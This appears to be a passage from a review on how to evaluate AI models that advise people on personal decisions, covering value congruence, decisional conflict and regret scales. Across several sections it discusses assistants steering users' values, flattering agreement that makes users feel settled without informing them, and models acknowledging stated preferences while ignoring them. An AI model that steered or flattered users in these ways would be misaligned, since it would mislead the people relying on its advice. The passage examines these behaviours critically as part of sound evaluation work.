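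In the 11 trials that counted choices at odds with people's stated values, the exercises reduced such choices by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6). If 30 in 100 people would otherwise have chosen against their values, 26 would do so after the exercise. The effect is small but fairly consistent across the trials. Many of the trials asked people to imagine a decision, and not all of them tested people's knowledge, so Witteman and colleagues couldn't tell whether people were choosing more in line with well-informed values or mistaken ones.

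Weighted scoring raised value congruence more than the other kinds of exercise did. Witteman and colleagues caution that this may be because the exercise resembles the measure. If a website shows the woman that moving scores 6.55 and staying scores 4.95, and she then moves, a researcher who repeats the calculation will find that her choice fits her values. She may have made a better decision, or she may simply have followed the website's scores. An assistant could also do very well on this measure by asking every user for three weights and recommending the option with the highest total.

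A conversation with an assistant is more like the exercises that Witteman and colleagues classify as open discussion, which, with some exceptions, did not show strong results. In a 2002 trial with 894 women who had heavy periods, those who discussed what mattered to them were more satisfied and less likely to choose the more invasive treatment, while information alone did not change women's choices. But in a trial with 99 people with advanced cancer, discussion improved communication about future care and also increased distress. These discussions took place between people, often in clinics, so they are only indirect evidence about assistants. Still, they give reason to doubt that talking about a decision is enough to align it with a person's values.

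### When people feel clear but their choices don't fit

When people feel clearer about their values, their choices don't reliably fit those values better. In experiments from 2020 that Witteman and colleagues include in their review, adults imagined having colon cancer and chose between two operations. Lists of pros and cons and simple rating scales lowered their decisional conflict (how uncertain they felt about which option to choose), but neither made their choices fit their values better.

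Yılmaz and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their trial with 282 Dutch adults who currently or previously had a cancer other than lung cancer. One group only read about surgery and radiotherapy. Another also ranked six features of the treatments. The third did an adaptive conjoint exercise, in which a computer showed them 12 pairs of unnamed treatments with different combinations of features, adjusted the pairs based on their earlier answers, and calculated what mattered most to them from their preferences. All three groups felt about equally clear about their values, averaging between 80 and 85 out of 100. But the odds of preferring the treatment that fitted their values were about 2.4 times as high after the conjoint exercise as after reading alone, and 1.9 times as high as after ranking.

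One explanation is that people already felt clear about what mattered to them and were partly wrong. Yılmaz and colleagues suggest that reading about the treatments may have been enough to make them feel that way. Compared with reading alone, the exercise left people who considered themselves worse with numbers feeling clearer, and those who considered themselves better with numbers feeling less clear.

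The gain in value congruence is hard to interpret because the researchers measured values differently in each group. They inferred the conjoint group's values from its choices between two packages, one always representing radiotherapy and the other surgery. A person who leans towards the surgery package twelve times will probably also say she prefers surgery. The reading-only group instead ranked single features, after stating a preference. The researchers also added value congruence to the study after collecting the data. The trial is good evidence that felt clarity can stay the same while another measure changes, but weaker evidence that the exercise improved anyone's decision.

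### Whether people have settled values to measure

All these methods assume that a person has values for the researcher to find. In *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, Howard, Bansback and colleagues (2017) tested how consistent people's stated values are by asking 810 patients aged 50 or over in Canadian family practices to rate what would matter to them near the end of life. The median rating was 10 out of 10 both for having more time with family and for not having death prolonged, two goals the researchers expected to conflict. They also expected people who cared more about living as long as possible to care less about comfort, but the two ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08, where −1 would be perfect opposition). The ratings barely predicted which life-sustaining treatments people wanted, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.13 in size.

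These patients weren't necessarily confused. A person can want both a long life and a comfortable one, and the patients didn't have to say which they would give up. The woman might likewise truthfully rate family time, pay and growth 10 out of 10 each, but her ratings wouldn't help anyone judge her choice. If she had to give them weights that add up to 1, she would have to make the trade-off.

It is less clear that she knew the answer before she had to give it. Howard and colleagues adopt the view that people can construct preferences only when they face a choice. On this view, the woman arrives at 0.40 only when she has to answer, and a different question might have led her to a different number. Some of the trials in Witteman and colleagues' review support this. Among men considering prostate cancer screening, a rating and ranking exercise increased the importance they gave to the risk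 of dying, while an exercise based on repeated choices between alternatives made them slightly less likely to name dying as their main concern. Neither exercise changed whether they intended to be screened.

People bring some long-held values to a decision. The woman has loved her mother for decades, and Witteman and colleagues list retrieving values from long-term memory among the things a good exercise can help with. If people constructed all their values on the spot, value congruence would mean little more than agreement between two answers given on the same afternoon. Still, she may never have had to decide how many Sunday lunches she would give up for a promotion, and the calculation needs that kind of answer. Researchers can be more confident in a result that stays the same across a range of plausible weights. In her case, the calculation favours moving at any weight on family time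 below two-thirds.

### When the conversation changes the values

An assistant can influence the answers more than a leaflet can. Researchers can check a leaflet for slant before the trial starts because every reader gets the same text, but an assistant's replies depend on what each person says, and a passing remark can lead to a long discussion. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) quotes Allen, Levy and Wilkinson's warning that language models could end up "subtly steering patients toward certain value hierarchies".

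Imagine that the woman tells the assistant she feels guilty about leaving her mother. It replies warmly and at length about how few years they may have left together, and pay and work hardly come up again. Afterwards she gives family time a weight of 0.8 and pay and growth 0.1 each, and she turns the job down. With these weights, staying totals 0.8 × 7 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 6.3 and moving totals 0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.1 × 7 = 5.5. A researcher who asks about her values only after the chat will record a congruent decision. With the weights she would have given that morning, staying totals 4.95 and moving totals 6.55, so the same decision is incongruent.

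A trial that measured values only at the end could therefore give an assistant credit for persuading people to change their values. To avoid this, researchers can also ask for the weights before the conversation and check whether any change was large enough to alter which option ranks first. Moving would still rank first if the weight rose from 0.40 to 0.60, but a rise to 0.80 would reverse the result.

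Measuring values beforehand has drawbacks too. Asking about values is itself a small values clarification exercise, so it may help people in the comparison group and make the assistant look less useful. Witteman and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether measuring value congruence affects the decision. Early answers may also be poorly informed. In decision-aid trials, researchers usually ask about values after people have read about the options.

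A conversation can also change the scores, so recording the weights beforehand isn't enough. Suppose a woman gives family time a weight of 0.8 from the start, which puts staying ahead of moving by 6.3 to 5.5. The assistant tells her that the higher salary would let her pay for her mother's care, which is also a way of looking after her mother. She raises moving's score for family time from 5 to 7, and moving now leads by 7.1 to 6.3, though her weights haven't changed. Researchers would need to record both the weights and the scores before and after the conversation.

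### Whether good advice should change what people value

A serious objection to treating the earlier weights as the true ones is that people ask for advice partly because they aren't sure what they should care about. A good friend might point out that the woman has talked about her mother for an hour and mentioned the salary once, and she might realise that she gave pay a weight of 0.35 because ambitious people are supposed to care about it. If she then changes her weights, she has understood herself better, but a measure based on her original weights would count the friend's help as harm.

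Human counselling also changes people's priorities. In a 1997 trial in Witteman and colleagues' review, 700 women with a close relative who had had breast or ovarian cancer considered a genetic test. Discussing the test made its limitations and risks seem more important to them and its benefits less important, but didn't change their intention to take it. The change in their answers can't show whether the counselling corrected an overly hopeful view of the test or passed on the counsellors' own caution.

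The reason a person's weights changed helps distinguish the two. If the woman learned from the conversation that her mother can no longer drive, her new weights are based on a fact, and she could explain them to her sister. If her weights return to where they were a week later, the conversation probably just affected her mood. Researchers can also have two groups discuss the same imagined decision with assistants instructed to favor opposite choices. If each group's weights shift toward the choice its assistant favored, the assistants are supplying the values. The section on regret covers Anthropic's attempt to estimate how often Claude distorts users' value judgments in real conversations.

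*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people want advice that challenges them. The researchers gave 121 adults in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their general values. They used the answers to work out which option best fit each person's values in each of eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. Participants then read replies from three AI advisors and said which one they would want to ask about a similar decision.

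| Advisor | Recommended option | Reasons | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully aligned | The one the person's values favoured | From the person's values | 31% |
| Decision-aligned | The one the person's values favoured | From a competing value | 29% |
| Reason-aligned | The other one | From the person's values | 40% |

The most popular advisor based its argument on what people cared about and recommended the other option. Park and colleagues suggest that people may appreciate an alternative grounded in their own values. If so, an assistant that always recommended the option with the highest weighted total would not give people the advice they most want.

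A simpler explanation, though, is that people ignored the reasons and just liked the alternative better in 40% of cases. That would produce much the same results, because two advisors recommended the option people were predicted to favour and shared 60% of the choices almost equally, while only one recommended the alternative. Park and colleagues predicted these preferences from the questionnaire and did not ask people directly, so such cases may have been common. The study did not include an advisor that recommended the alternative for a competing reason, which it needed to separate the two explanations.

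People's preferences also depended on what the AI would do. When participants considered using the same advisors for new tasks, they no longer preferred the reason-aligned advisor over the fully aligned one. The share who wanted no advisor rose from 12% when they would consult it to 38% when it would act on their behalf. These results don't show which advisor leads to better decisions, because Park and colleagues measured which advisor people would choose and not what they decided.

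### How models respond to stated preferences

An assistant can only help people choose in line with their values if its advice takes account of what they tell it. Basu tested this with the language models GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model received one clinical case about cancer and one about the heart, with either no stated preference or one of 12 statements from the patient. In one statement, the patient cared more about quality of life than about its length. The models recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

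All four models acknowledged the patient's preference every time, but their recommendations changed by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible change. When a preference clearly called for more or less aggressive treatment, Gemini's recommendations shifted that way in 62.5% of cases, Claude's and GPT-5.2's in 75%, and DeepSeek's in all of them. With no stated preference, GPT-5.2's recommendations averaged 3.5 for aggressiveness, while Claude's and Gemini's averaged 2.0. That 1.5-point gap is larger than the average effect of a patient's stated preference in any model.

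A small change can be appropriate. Some of the statements, such as wanting control over the decision, give little reason to treat more or less aggressively, and a patient with chest pain may need the same tests whatever she prefers. Basu used only two cases, ran each combination once and relied on the models' own ratings. Newer models have replaced the four he tested. The experiment is better evidence that a model can acknowledge a preference without acting on it than of how large that gap is in general.

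Basu also tried to make GPT-5.2 more responsive. Telling it to list the patient's values before reasoning did not help. When he told it to score each treatment against several weighted criteria, much as in the job-offer calculation, it moved in the right direction for five of eight preferences instead of four. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Researchers can run a similar check on any assistant without recruiting participants, by describing the job offer twice with the same facts and scores but giving family time a weight of 0.40 in one version and 0.80 in the other. Weighted scoring favours moving in the first version and staying in the second. If the assistant recommends moving both times, its advice does not reflect the weight each woman gave to family time, even if it tells her that it understands how much her mother means to her.

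## Decisional conflict, confidence and satisfaction

An assistant can leave the woman feeling better about her decision even if it ignores what she said about her mother. Medical researchers usually measure such feelings with the Decisional Conflict Scale, a questionnaire about how uncertain a person feels and why. Most treat a lower score as an improvement, but critics have argued since 2007 that this is a mistake. Their argument matters more for assistants than for leaflets, because an assistant can tell the user that she is right.

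### The questionnaire and its scoring

Janis and Mann described decisional conflict as wanting to accept and reject an option at the same time. Nurses adopted the idea as a diagnosis in 1988, and O'Connor, a researcher in Ottawa, turned it into a questionnaire in the 1990s (Pozzar, Berry and Hong, 2019, *Item response theory analysis and properties of decisional conflict scales*). The standard version, which O'Connor (1993) sets out in the scale's *User Manual*, has 16 statements in five subscales. People first say which option they prefer, which doesn't count towards the score, and then rate each statement from "strongly agree" (0) to "strongly disagree" (4). The researcher averages the ratings and multiplies by 25, so scores run from 0 (no conflict) to 100 (extreme conflict).

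Suppose the woman leans towards accepting the job and answers like this:

| Subscale (number of statements) | One of the statements | Her answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed (3) | "I know the benefits of each option." | 0, 1, 2 | 25.0 |
| Values clarity (3) | "I am clear about which benefits matter most to me." | 1, 1, 3 | 41.7 |
| Support (3) | "I have enough advice to make a choice." | 1, 3, 2 | 50.0 |
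| Uncertainty (3) | "I feel sure about what to choose." | 3, 3, 4 | 83.3 |
| Effective decision (4) | "I expect to stick with my decision." | 2, 2, 3, 2 | 56.3 |
| **Total (16)** | | **Sum: 33** | **51.6** |

Her total score is 33 ÷ 16 × 25 = 51.6. According to O'Connor, people who score below 25 tend to carry out their decisions, and those who score above 37.5 tend to delay or feel unsure about going ahead. Her score is well above 37.5, so a researcher would expect her to put off answering the employer.

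The subscales are not equally reliable. Pozzar and colleagues analysed the answers of 473 men who were choosing a treatment for early prostate cancer, leaving out the effective-decision statements because the men had not yet decided. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers within a group of statements go together and is 1 if they match perfectly, was at least 0.85 for three subscales but only 0.57 for support. The support subscale combines having support, having enough advice and choosing without pressure. These needn't go together, since the woman's mother may support her and also press her to stay.

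### Why the scale became so common

The Decisional Conflict Scale is free, takes a few minutes and suits almost any decision with small changes of wording. Researchers who use it don't have to work out what people should know or which option fits their values. *Decisional Conflict Scale Use over 20 Years* (2019) found 394 articles that had used it by March 2015, most often to evaluate decision support. In the 2017 edition of the Cochrane review, 63 of the 105 trials measured decisional conflict.

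Decisional conflict scores are also somewhat related to what people know and do. O'Connor cites an analysis by Sun in which, for each one-unit rise in the score, people were 59 times more likely to change their minds, 23 times more likely to delay and three times more likely to fail a knowledge test. The unit is presumably one point on the older 1-to-5 scoring, which equals 25 points out of 100. A high score can therefore be a sign that someone lacks information.

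Many researchers go further and take a low score as proof of a good decision. In *Decision-Making in Refractory Overactive Bladder*, Mohamed-Ahmed, Rantell and colleagues (2026) gave a 39-page decision aid to women who were choosing between treatments such as Botox injections and an implanted nerve stimulator. None of the 25 women in the analysis scored above 25, and the average was 13.7. Mohamed-Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the aid supported high-quality decisions. But the study had no comparison group, no scores from before the women read the aid and no knowledge test. The women had also discussed their options in the clinic, and completed the questionnaire after a follow-up appointment six to eight weeks later.

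The timing of the measurement alone can make a large difference to decisional conflict scores. *Evaluating the feasibility of conducting a trial using a patient decision aid* describes a small trial with people considering an implanted defibrillator, a device that corrects dangerous heart rhythms. Before they saw the specialist, those who had used a decision aid scored 27.3 on average and those who had received usual care scored 49.4. After the operation, the averages were 21.2 and 29.9. The usual-care average fell by almost 20 points, and the gap between the groups shrank from 22 points to 9. The second set of scores covers slightly fewer people, but that is unlikely to explain such a drop. People probably feel less torn once they have seen a specialist, made up their minds and had the operation. Most of the studies in the 20-year review did not report when in the process they measured conflict,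 so their scores are hard to interpret.

### The case against treating low conflict as success

Nelson, Han and colleagues (2007), in *Rethinking the objectives of decision aids*, called the goal of reducing decisional conflict "conceptually untenable" and proposed dropping it. Much of the case against the goal follows from ideas that the scale's supporters already accept:

1. In a preference-sensitive decision, people have to give up something they value whichever option they choose.
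2. People who understand what they would give up will often feel torn. O'Connor herself writes that conflict is more likely when the stakes are high and people must trade one value against another.
3. Feeling torn can help, because it gives people a reason to keep thinking.
4. People can also end the feeling without thinking, for example by ignoring the drawbacks of the option they favour. Janis and Mann saw the wish for quick relief from the stress of a hard choice as a cause of bad decisions.
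5. A lower score could therefore mean that someone has worked through the conflict or that she has avoided it, and the score alone can't show which.

The third premise is the most open to doubt. *(Re)Conceptualising ‘good’ proxy decision-making for research*, a review about people who decide on behalf of others, describes the view that conflict promotes appropriate deliberation as a challenge to the older assumption that conflict is always harmful. But conflict can exhaust people. The woman might spend nine of her ten days worrying and learn nothing more about the firm or the rents. The argument still holds if conflict is only sometimes useful. If well-informed people often feel torn for good reason, a low score isn't a reliable sign of a good decision.

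O'Connor's account suggests a reply, because it separates a decision's inherent difficulty from causes of difficulty that others can address, such as missing information, unclear values and pressure from other people. Decision aids are supposed to reduce those causes. This is a good defence of the informed and values-clarity subscales but a weaker one of the total score, which also includes agreement with "This decision is easy for me to make". Finding a hard decision easy doesn't make the decision better.

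### Whether conflict that persists is different

The statistician Andrew Vickers revived the argument in *Decisional Conflict, Regret, and the Burden of Rational Decision Making* (2017), which treats conflict as part of deciding rationally. On this view, the woman should find her choice hard if she understands what the job offers and how much less she would see of her mother. An assistant that made the choice feel easy might have done so by drawing her attention away from one of these considerations.

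One possible reply is that conflict matters if it persists. A woman who is still torn after accepting a job offer may put off handing in her notice, or withdraw a few days later. Conflict may also be an early sign of regret. *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* (Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues, 2016) reports a link between conflict and regret among 258 patients in Canada, who answered the questions about regret two weeks after seeing the doctor.

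Vickers's position still leaves room for an answer, because a reason for feeling torn can persist too. If the woman moves, she will keep missing her mother, and she may still feel drawn to home without having chosen badly or needing more help. The link between conflict and regret doesn't settle the matter either, since a hard choice between two options with serious drawbacks could cause both. In that case, easing the conflict before the choice would not prevent regret afterwards. The Cochrane results fit this explanation, since people who used decision aids felt better informed and clearer about their values but regretted their decisions about as much as people who did not use them.

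Some of the link between decisional conflict and regret may also come from overlap in the questions. *Latent Profiles of Decision Regret and Associated Factors*, a study of cancer patients with devices for long-term access to a vein, measured both at the same time, after doctors had placed the device. According to the paper, the two measures may overlap when taken at that point, especially in the conflict scale's uncertainty and effective-decision subscales. For example, someone who regrets a choice is unlikely to agree that she is satisfied with it.

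Both sides could accept a more modest use of the scale, in which a persistently high score is a reason to look for the cause. An assistant can help if the woman still doesn't know what she would pay in rent, but there may be nothing to fix if she knows all the facts and is sad about leaving.

### How agreement could lower the score

Suppose the woman tells an assistant that she is inclined to accept, and it replies that she has clearly thought this through and that taking the job sounds like the right step. It gives her no new facts about pay, rent or the firm and doesn't ask what she would miss. If she then fills in the questionnaire again, her answers might change like this:

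| Subscale | Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 25.0 | 25.0 | Nothing |
| Values clarity | 41.7 | 41.7 | Nothing |
| Support | 50.0 | 25.0 | She now has someone's backing and enough advice |
| Uncertainty | 83.3 | 16.7 | She feels sure, and the choice seems fairly easy |
| Effective decision | 56.3 | 12.5 | She is satisfied and expects to stick with it |
| **Total** | **51.6** | **23.4** | **The sum of her answers falls from 33 to 15** |

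Her total has fallen from well above the higher cut-off to just below the lower one, although she has learned nothing new and is no clearer about what matters to her. If she was wrong about her take-home pay before, she still is. In a trial that reported only the total, this conversation would look better than one in which the assistant told her about tax and left her more worried.

The example is invented, but it shows which subscales an assistant's agreement can most easily affect. The uncertainty and effective-decision statements are about how settled a person feels, which agreement can change directly. Agreement can also affect the support subscale, because an agreeable assistant does provide a kind of support, whatever the quality of its advice. The informed and values-clarity statements are more specific. A person has to consider whether she knows the risks of each option, and praise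 for her judgement doesn't tell her what they are.

This problem affects these two subscales less, but it still affects them. The woman felt well informed even though she was wrong about her take-home pay, and a long, fluent reply could strengthen that feeling.

Real decision aids tend to produce a different pattern from the one in the example. In the defibrillator trial, before the specialist appointment, the group with the aid scored about 31 points lower than the usual-care group on both the informed and the values-clarity subscales. The gap was 24 points for uncertainty and 14 each for support and effective decision. O'Connor reports a similar pattern in studies that compared two kinds of decision support. Scores on the informed subscale consistently differed by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), while uncertainty scores differed by 0.06 to 0.3.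 If an assistant greatly lowered uncertainty but barely changed the informed and values-clarity scores, researchers would have reason to suspect that it was reassuring people without helping them decide. They should therefore report all five subscales as well as the total.

### Confidence, satisfaction and ratings of advice

Researchers who study assistants more often ask shorter questions, such as how confident people are, whether they trust the assistant and whether they would use it again. Confidence helps people act on a good choice, but it also makes those who have the facts wrong less likely to check them. In Bean and colleagues' trial, people who had used GPT-4o were about as confident as the control group, although people who used the models were worse at naming the illness. Studies that measure confidence should therefore measure knowledge too.

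Satisfaction can refer either to the decision or to the conversation. The woman may be pleased with a kind and clear reply but unhappy with her choice, or she may resent an assistant for bringing up her mother's health and later be glad that it did. A developer who asks whether she wants to use the assistant again learns whether she is likely to return. She might return because the advice was good, because the assistant was available at midnight, or because it agreed with her.

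Asking other people to judge the advice avoids some of this, because they have no stake in being told they are right. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post they collected the most popular reply, another highly rated reply, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. They recruited 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, counsellors and human-resources staff, to judge the replies without knowing who had written them. The raters scored each reply on six qualities, including whether it was likely to work and whether they would ask its author for advice again, and then ranked the four.

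The raters preferred both models' replies to even the most popular human replies. They rated GPT-4o slightly higher than the newer GPT-5 on most qualities, though GPT-5 seemed less sycophantic. When Kumar and colleagues asked which advice would do the most good if the person followed it for several months, the models' lead over the human replies grew.

That last ranking is a prediction of benefit, because nobody in the study followed the advice. The raters also judged only single replies. In a longer conversation, the person who wrote the post might have explained that she had already tried the plan. Many self-discipline problems also involve carrying out a choice already made, which the usual idea of decision quality doesn't cover.

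A second experiment suggests that presentation affects such ratings. Kumar and colleagues had a language model edit the popular human replies and GPT-4o's replies, either freely or guided by comments from the first group of raters. Another 49 raters compared the results. The freely edited human replies ranked first overall, and the human replies edited under guidance ranked last. The freely edited human replies averaged 317 words, compared with 120 for the guided versions and 113 for the originals, so raters may partly have preferred longer, fuller answers. When raters considered long-term benefit instead, GPT-4o's freely edited replies ranked first.

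### A trial with real money

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, tested whether better-liked advice changes what people do. Of the 572 participants, 423 made a decision and the rest served as human advisors. Each decision-maker entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize to keep and how much to donate to the Against Malaria Foundation. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's choice, so the decision involved real money.

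Participants were randomly assigned to discuss the decision in a live text chat with an assistant (OpenAI's GPT-5.5), to discuss it with another participant, or to decide without advice. Everyone knew which kind of advisor they were supposed to have. People in the two advice groups first stated how much they were inclined to give, then had the conversation and made their final choice.

| | Assistant | Another person | No advice |
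|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation (95% confidence interval) | £25.8 (21.9 to 29.7) | £28.3 (24.5 to 32.2) | £30.4 (26.2 to 34.5) |
| Average confidence in the decision | 82.7 | 83.4 | 78.7 |
| Trustworthiness of the advisor (1 to 7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Rationality of the advisor (1 to 7) | 5.82 | 4.45 | – |
| How far the advisor agreed and reassured (1 to 7) | 5.68 | 4.81 | – |
| Advisor affirmed the person's plan | 87% | 47% | – |

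Participants clearly preferred the assistant, found its advice more convincing and of higher quality, and said it had changed their minds slightly more. Yet the three groups did not differ significantly in how much they gave or how confident they were. A developer who compared the two advisors only by their ratings would have judged the assistant far better, despite no clear difference in behaviour.

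People who talked to the assistant gave £4.60 less on average than people without advice, and the data are compatible with anything from about £10 less to £1 more, so the result doesn't prove that advice had no effect. The evidence on whether advice raises confidence is also weak. Both advice groups were four or five points more confident than the group without advice, which could be a small benefit of talking to anyone or chance.

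Comparing the assistant with the human advisors is more informative. The assistant affirmed people's plans almost twice as often, yet its users were no more confident. The data were about 7.5 times more likely if the two groups were equally confident than under the range of differences the researchers tested. This counts against the prediction that agreement alone makes people more confident, but it is not a full test, because people who decided alone were already fairly confident and dividing a possible prize is a much smaller matter than moving to another city. Maier and colleagues also did not use the Decisional Conflict Scale, so they could not tell whether people felt less torn.

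The conversations help explain why the ratings differed so much. The assistant wrote 525 words on average and the human advisors 65. The assistant also gave facts about the charity and reasons for its advice more often, as scored by a model grader (a language model applying written rules). Agreement may have helped too, because with both kinds of advisor, people who saw more agreement and reassurance were less likely to think the advisor was trying to manipulate them. The human advisors were also at a disadvantage because only 64% of the people who talked to one believed it was a person, but the main results were the same among those who believed this.

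Behaviour may not have differed because the assistant and the human advisors recommended similar amounts. When they named an amount, the assistant suggested £36.70 on average and the human advisors £35.90. Yet when Maier and colleagues put the decision to the model directly, without a conversation, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it moved towards what the user had in mind. Someone who tested the model only with direct questions would have expected it to push people to give everything away.

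The donation amounts don't show whether people decided well, because there is no correct donation, and Maier and colleagues did not test what people knew about the charity or ask how much they valued helping others compared with having the money themselves. Similar averages can also hide large changes in individual choices. After talking to the assistant, one person gave £96 less than first planned and another £73 less. Among those who talked to a person, one gave £97 less and another £72 more. Any of these changes might have brought the donation closer to what the person cared about or further from it.

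## Regret

Researchers can ask people some time after a decision whether they wish they had chosen differently. Decision regret is distress or remorse about a past choice. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making*, a review about women with cancer deciding whether to preserve their fertility, distinguishes regret from disappointment because regret involves self-blame or a sense of responsibility. If the woman with the job offer moves and the summer is wet, she may be disappointed, and she feels regret if she thinks she should have stayed.

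Regret can be about different parts of a decision, and psychologists distinguish three kinds:

- Option regret is about the choice itself. The woman wishes she had stayed near her mother.
- Outcome regret is about what happened afterwards. The firm went bankrupt, and she is sorry about that, but she would accept again on the same information.
- Process regret is about how she decided. The job suits her, but she accepted it after one evening with an assistant and never phoned anyone who had worked there.

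### The Decision Regret Scale

Researchers usually measure regret with the Decision Regret Scale. *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale* (Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues, 2003) tested it on four groups of patients facing different health decisions. The scale is free, and the terms of use on the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Decision Regret Scale* page let researchers insert the name of a particular decision. People rate five statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Researchers convert each answer *a* to (*a* − 1) × 25 points, or to (5 − *a*) × 25 for the two statements that express regret or harm. The score is the average of the five results and ranges from 0 (no regret) to 100.

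Suppose the woman took the job and answers 2, 4, 2, 5 and 2 six months later:

| Statement (the third slightly shortened) | Her answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision. | 2 (agree) | 25 |
| I regret the choice that was made. | 4 (disagree) | 25 |
| I would go for the same choice if I had to do it again. | 2 (agree) | 25 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm. | 5 (strongly disagree) | 0 |
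| The decision was a wise one. | 2 (agree) | 25 |
| **Score** | | **100 ÷ 5 = 20** |

Becerra-Perez and colleagues class scores from 5 to 25 as mild regret and scores of 30 or more as moderate to strong, though they note that researchers have not agreed on cut-offs. By that standard the woman has mild regret, even though she disagrees with the statement that she regrets her choice. Someone who gives a favourable answer to every statement but never chooses "strongly" scores 25. Differences at the low end of the scale may therefore reflect how emphatically people answer more than how much regret they feel.

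*Does a decision aid for prostate cancer affect different aspects of decisional regret* (van Tol-Geerdink, Leer and colleagues, 2015) classed four of the five statements as option regret and the fifth, about harm, as outcome regret. It also introduced separate questionnaires for the three kinds of regret. None of the five statements is directly about how the person decided. "The decision was a wise one" comes closest, but Baron and Hershey's participants judged the same decision less favourably when it turned out badly, so the woman may call hers unwise only because the firm failed. *The importance and complexity of regret in the measurement of 'good' decisions* (Joseph-Williams, Edwards and Elwyn, 2011) reviewed the available questionnaires and concluded that none measured regret comprehensively.

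### Why low scores are a problem for trials

Most people report little regret about ordinary medical decisions. Becerra-Perez and colleagues followed up 258 family-practice patients, of whom 43% scored zero for regret and only 12% scored 30 or more. The median score was 5 and the mean was 11.7. *Decision regret after external beam radiotherapy and high dose-rate brachytherapy boost* reports nearly the same distribution among 108 men at least two years after radiotherapy for prostate cancer; 49% scored zero and the median was 5.

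Regret scores are higher after harder decisions. Naye, Tousignant-Laflamme and colleagues (2025), in *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, asked 1,373 Canadians about the hardest decision they had faced in their pain care, such as whether to have surgery or stop a treatment. The mean was 28.8, and 84% scored above zero. These figures probably overstate regret about pain care in general, because people asked to pick their hardest decision may well think of one that went badly. But *Decision regret in patients with head-and-neck cancer undergoing radiotherapy* also reports a fairly high mean, 23.6, among patients who were not asked to pick a hard decision.

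A decision aid can't lower the regret scores of people who already score zero, a limit known as a floor effect. In a trial with patients like those in the family practices, 43 of every 100 would score zero without an aid, and about 12 would score 30 or more. Suppose those 12 average 40 points, and an aid halves their scores without changing anyone else's. They would be much better off, but the average for the whole group would fall by only 0.12 × 20 = 2.4 points. The pooled Cochrane result is compatible with a drop of that size.

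A trial that uses average regret as its main outcome therefore needs a large sample. Researchers can get more from the scale by also reporting how many people score 30 or more, or by recruiting people who face a hard choice. The woman with the job offer would be a more useful participant than someone choosing between two similar phone contracts.

### Why better decisions may not reduce regret

The floor effect isn't a complete explanation, because decision aids have also failed to reduce regret clearly where there was room for it to fall. Van Tol-Geerdink and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 240 Dutch men who had prostate cancer and could have either surgery or radiotherapy. All of them discussed the choice with a specialist, and 163 also went through a decision aid with a researcher. A year after treatment, the men without the aid averaged 19.4 on the Decision Regret Scale and the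 men with it 16.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the aid had changed how the men decided. Of those who used it, 95% said they had been involved in the choice, compared with 83% of the others.

The aid could not change how well the treatment went. About two-thirds of the men in each group had serious side effects, meaning a marked decline in urinary, bowel or sexual function. Among men who had received usual care, those with serious side effects had an average regret score of 23.9, compared with 12.8 for those without. The researchers had predicted in the plan they filed with the Dutch register Onderzoek met Mensen that regret would depend on bad outcomes and not on whether patients took part in the choice.

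Luck also matters when people decide for someone else. In *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors*, Andersen, Butler and colleagues (2023) questioned 748 Americans who had made decisions about life support for a critically ill patient, usually a close relative. Six months later, regret was 10.1 points higher if the patient had died or was severely disabled, after allowing for other factors. The participants came from a trial of a nurse-led support programme, which made no significant difference to median regret. But all the factors analysed, including the patient's outcome, together explained only about 6% of the variation in regret, so such luck can't be the main reason some people regret more than others.

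Researchers may also record the wrong outcome. *Decision regret and long-term weight evolution following laparoscopic sleeve gastrectomy* (Yang, Brazeau-Porrello and colleagues, 2025) reports on 46 people who had surgery to shrink the stomach so that they could qualify for a kidney transplant. After a median of eight years, 69% of those who had received a kidney reported no regret, as did 64% of those who had not. The five people with moderate to strong regret had all lost the intended weight. In interviews, patients gave reasons for regret such as a changed relationship with food and distress about their relationships with other people. The study is small, but it suggests that people can achieve the intended outcome and still regret the decision. The woman, for example, might get the promotion she moved for but regret the move because she has made no friends.

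Yang and colleagues suggest that people who did not get a kidney may have felt they had done everything they could. This fits decision justification theory, which holds that people regret a bad outcome less if they believe they had good reasons for their choice. If the theory is right, a decision aid should reduce regret most when the outcome is bad. The Dutch trial provides tentative evidence of this. Among the 121 men with serious side effects, the average regret score was 17.8 for those who had used the aid and 23.9 for the others. Among the remaining men, the averages were 11.4 and 12.8. The gap among men with serious side effects narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so confirming it would take a bigger trial.

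van Tol-Geerdink and colleagues found that the men in their trial who felt more responsible for the decision tended to regret it less (a correlation of −0.40 with option regret). They had taken seriously the possibility that an aid might increase regret, by making people feel responsible for a choice and so blame themselves more when it goes badly, because some doctors hesitate to share all the facts for that reason.

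People can also justify a decision afterwards, however they made it. Van Tol-Geerdink and colleagues discuss earlier research in which patients remembered a decision as easier when the treatment had gone well. They also cite other researchers' suggestion that patients with problems after treatment may come to believe they never had much choice. Whether or not she had looked into the rent, the woman could tell herself that nobody would have refused such a salary. If people in both groups of a trial reassure themselves like this, they will report similar regret even when one group decided better.

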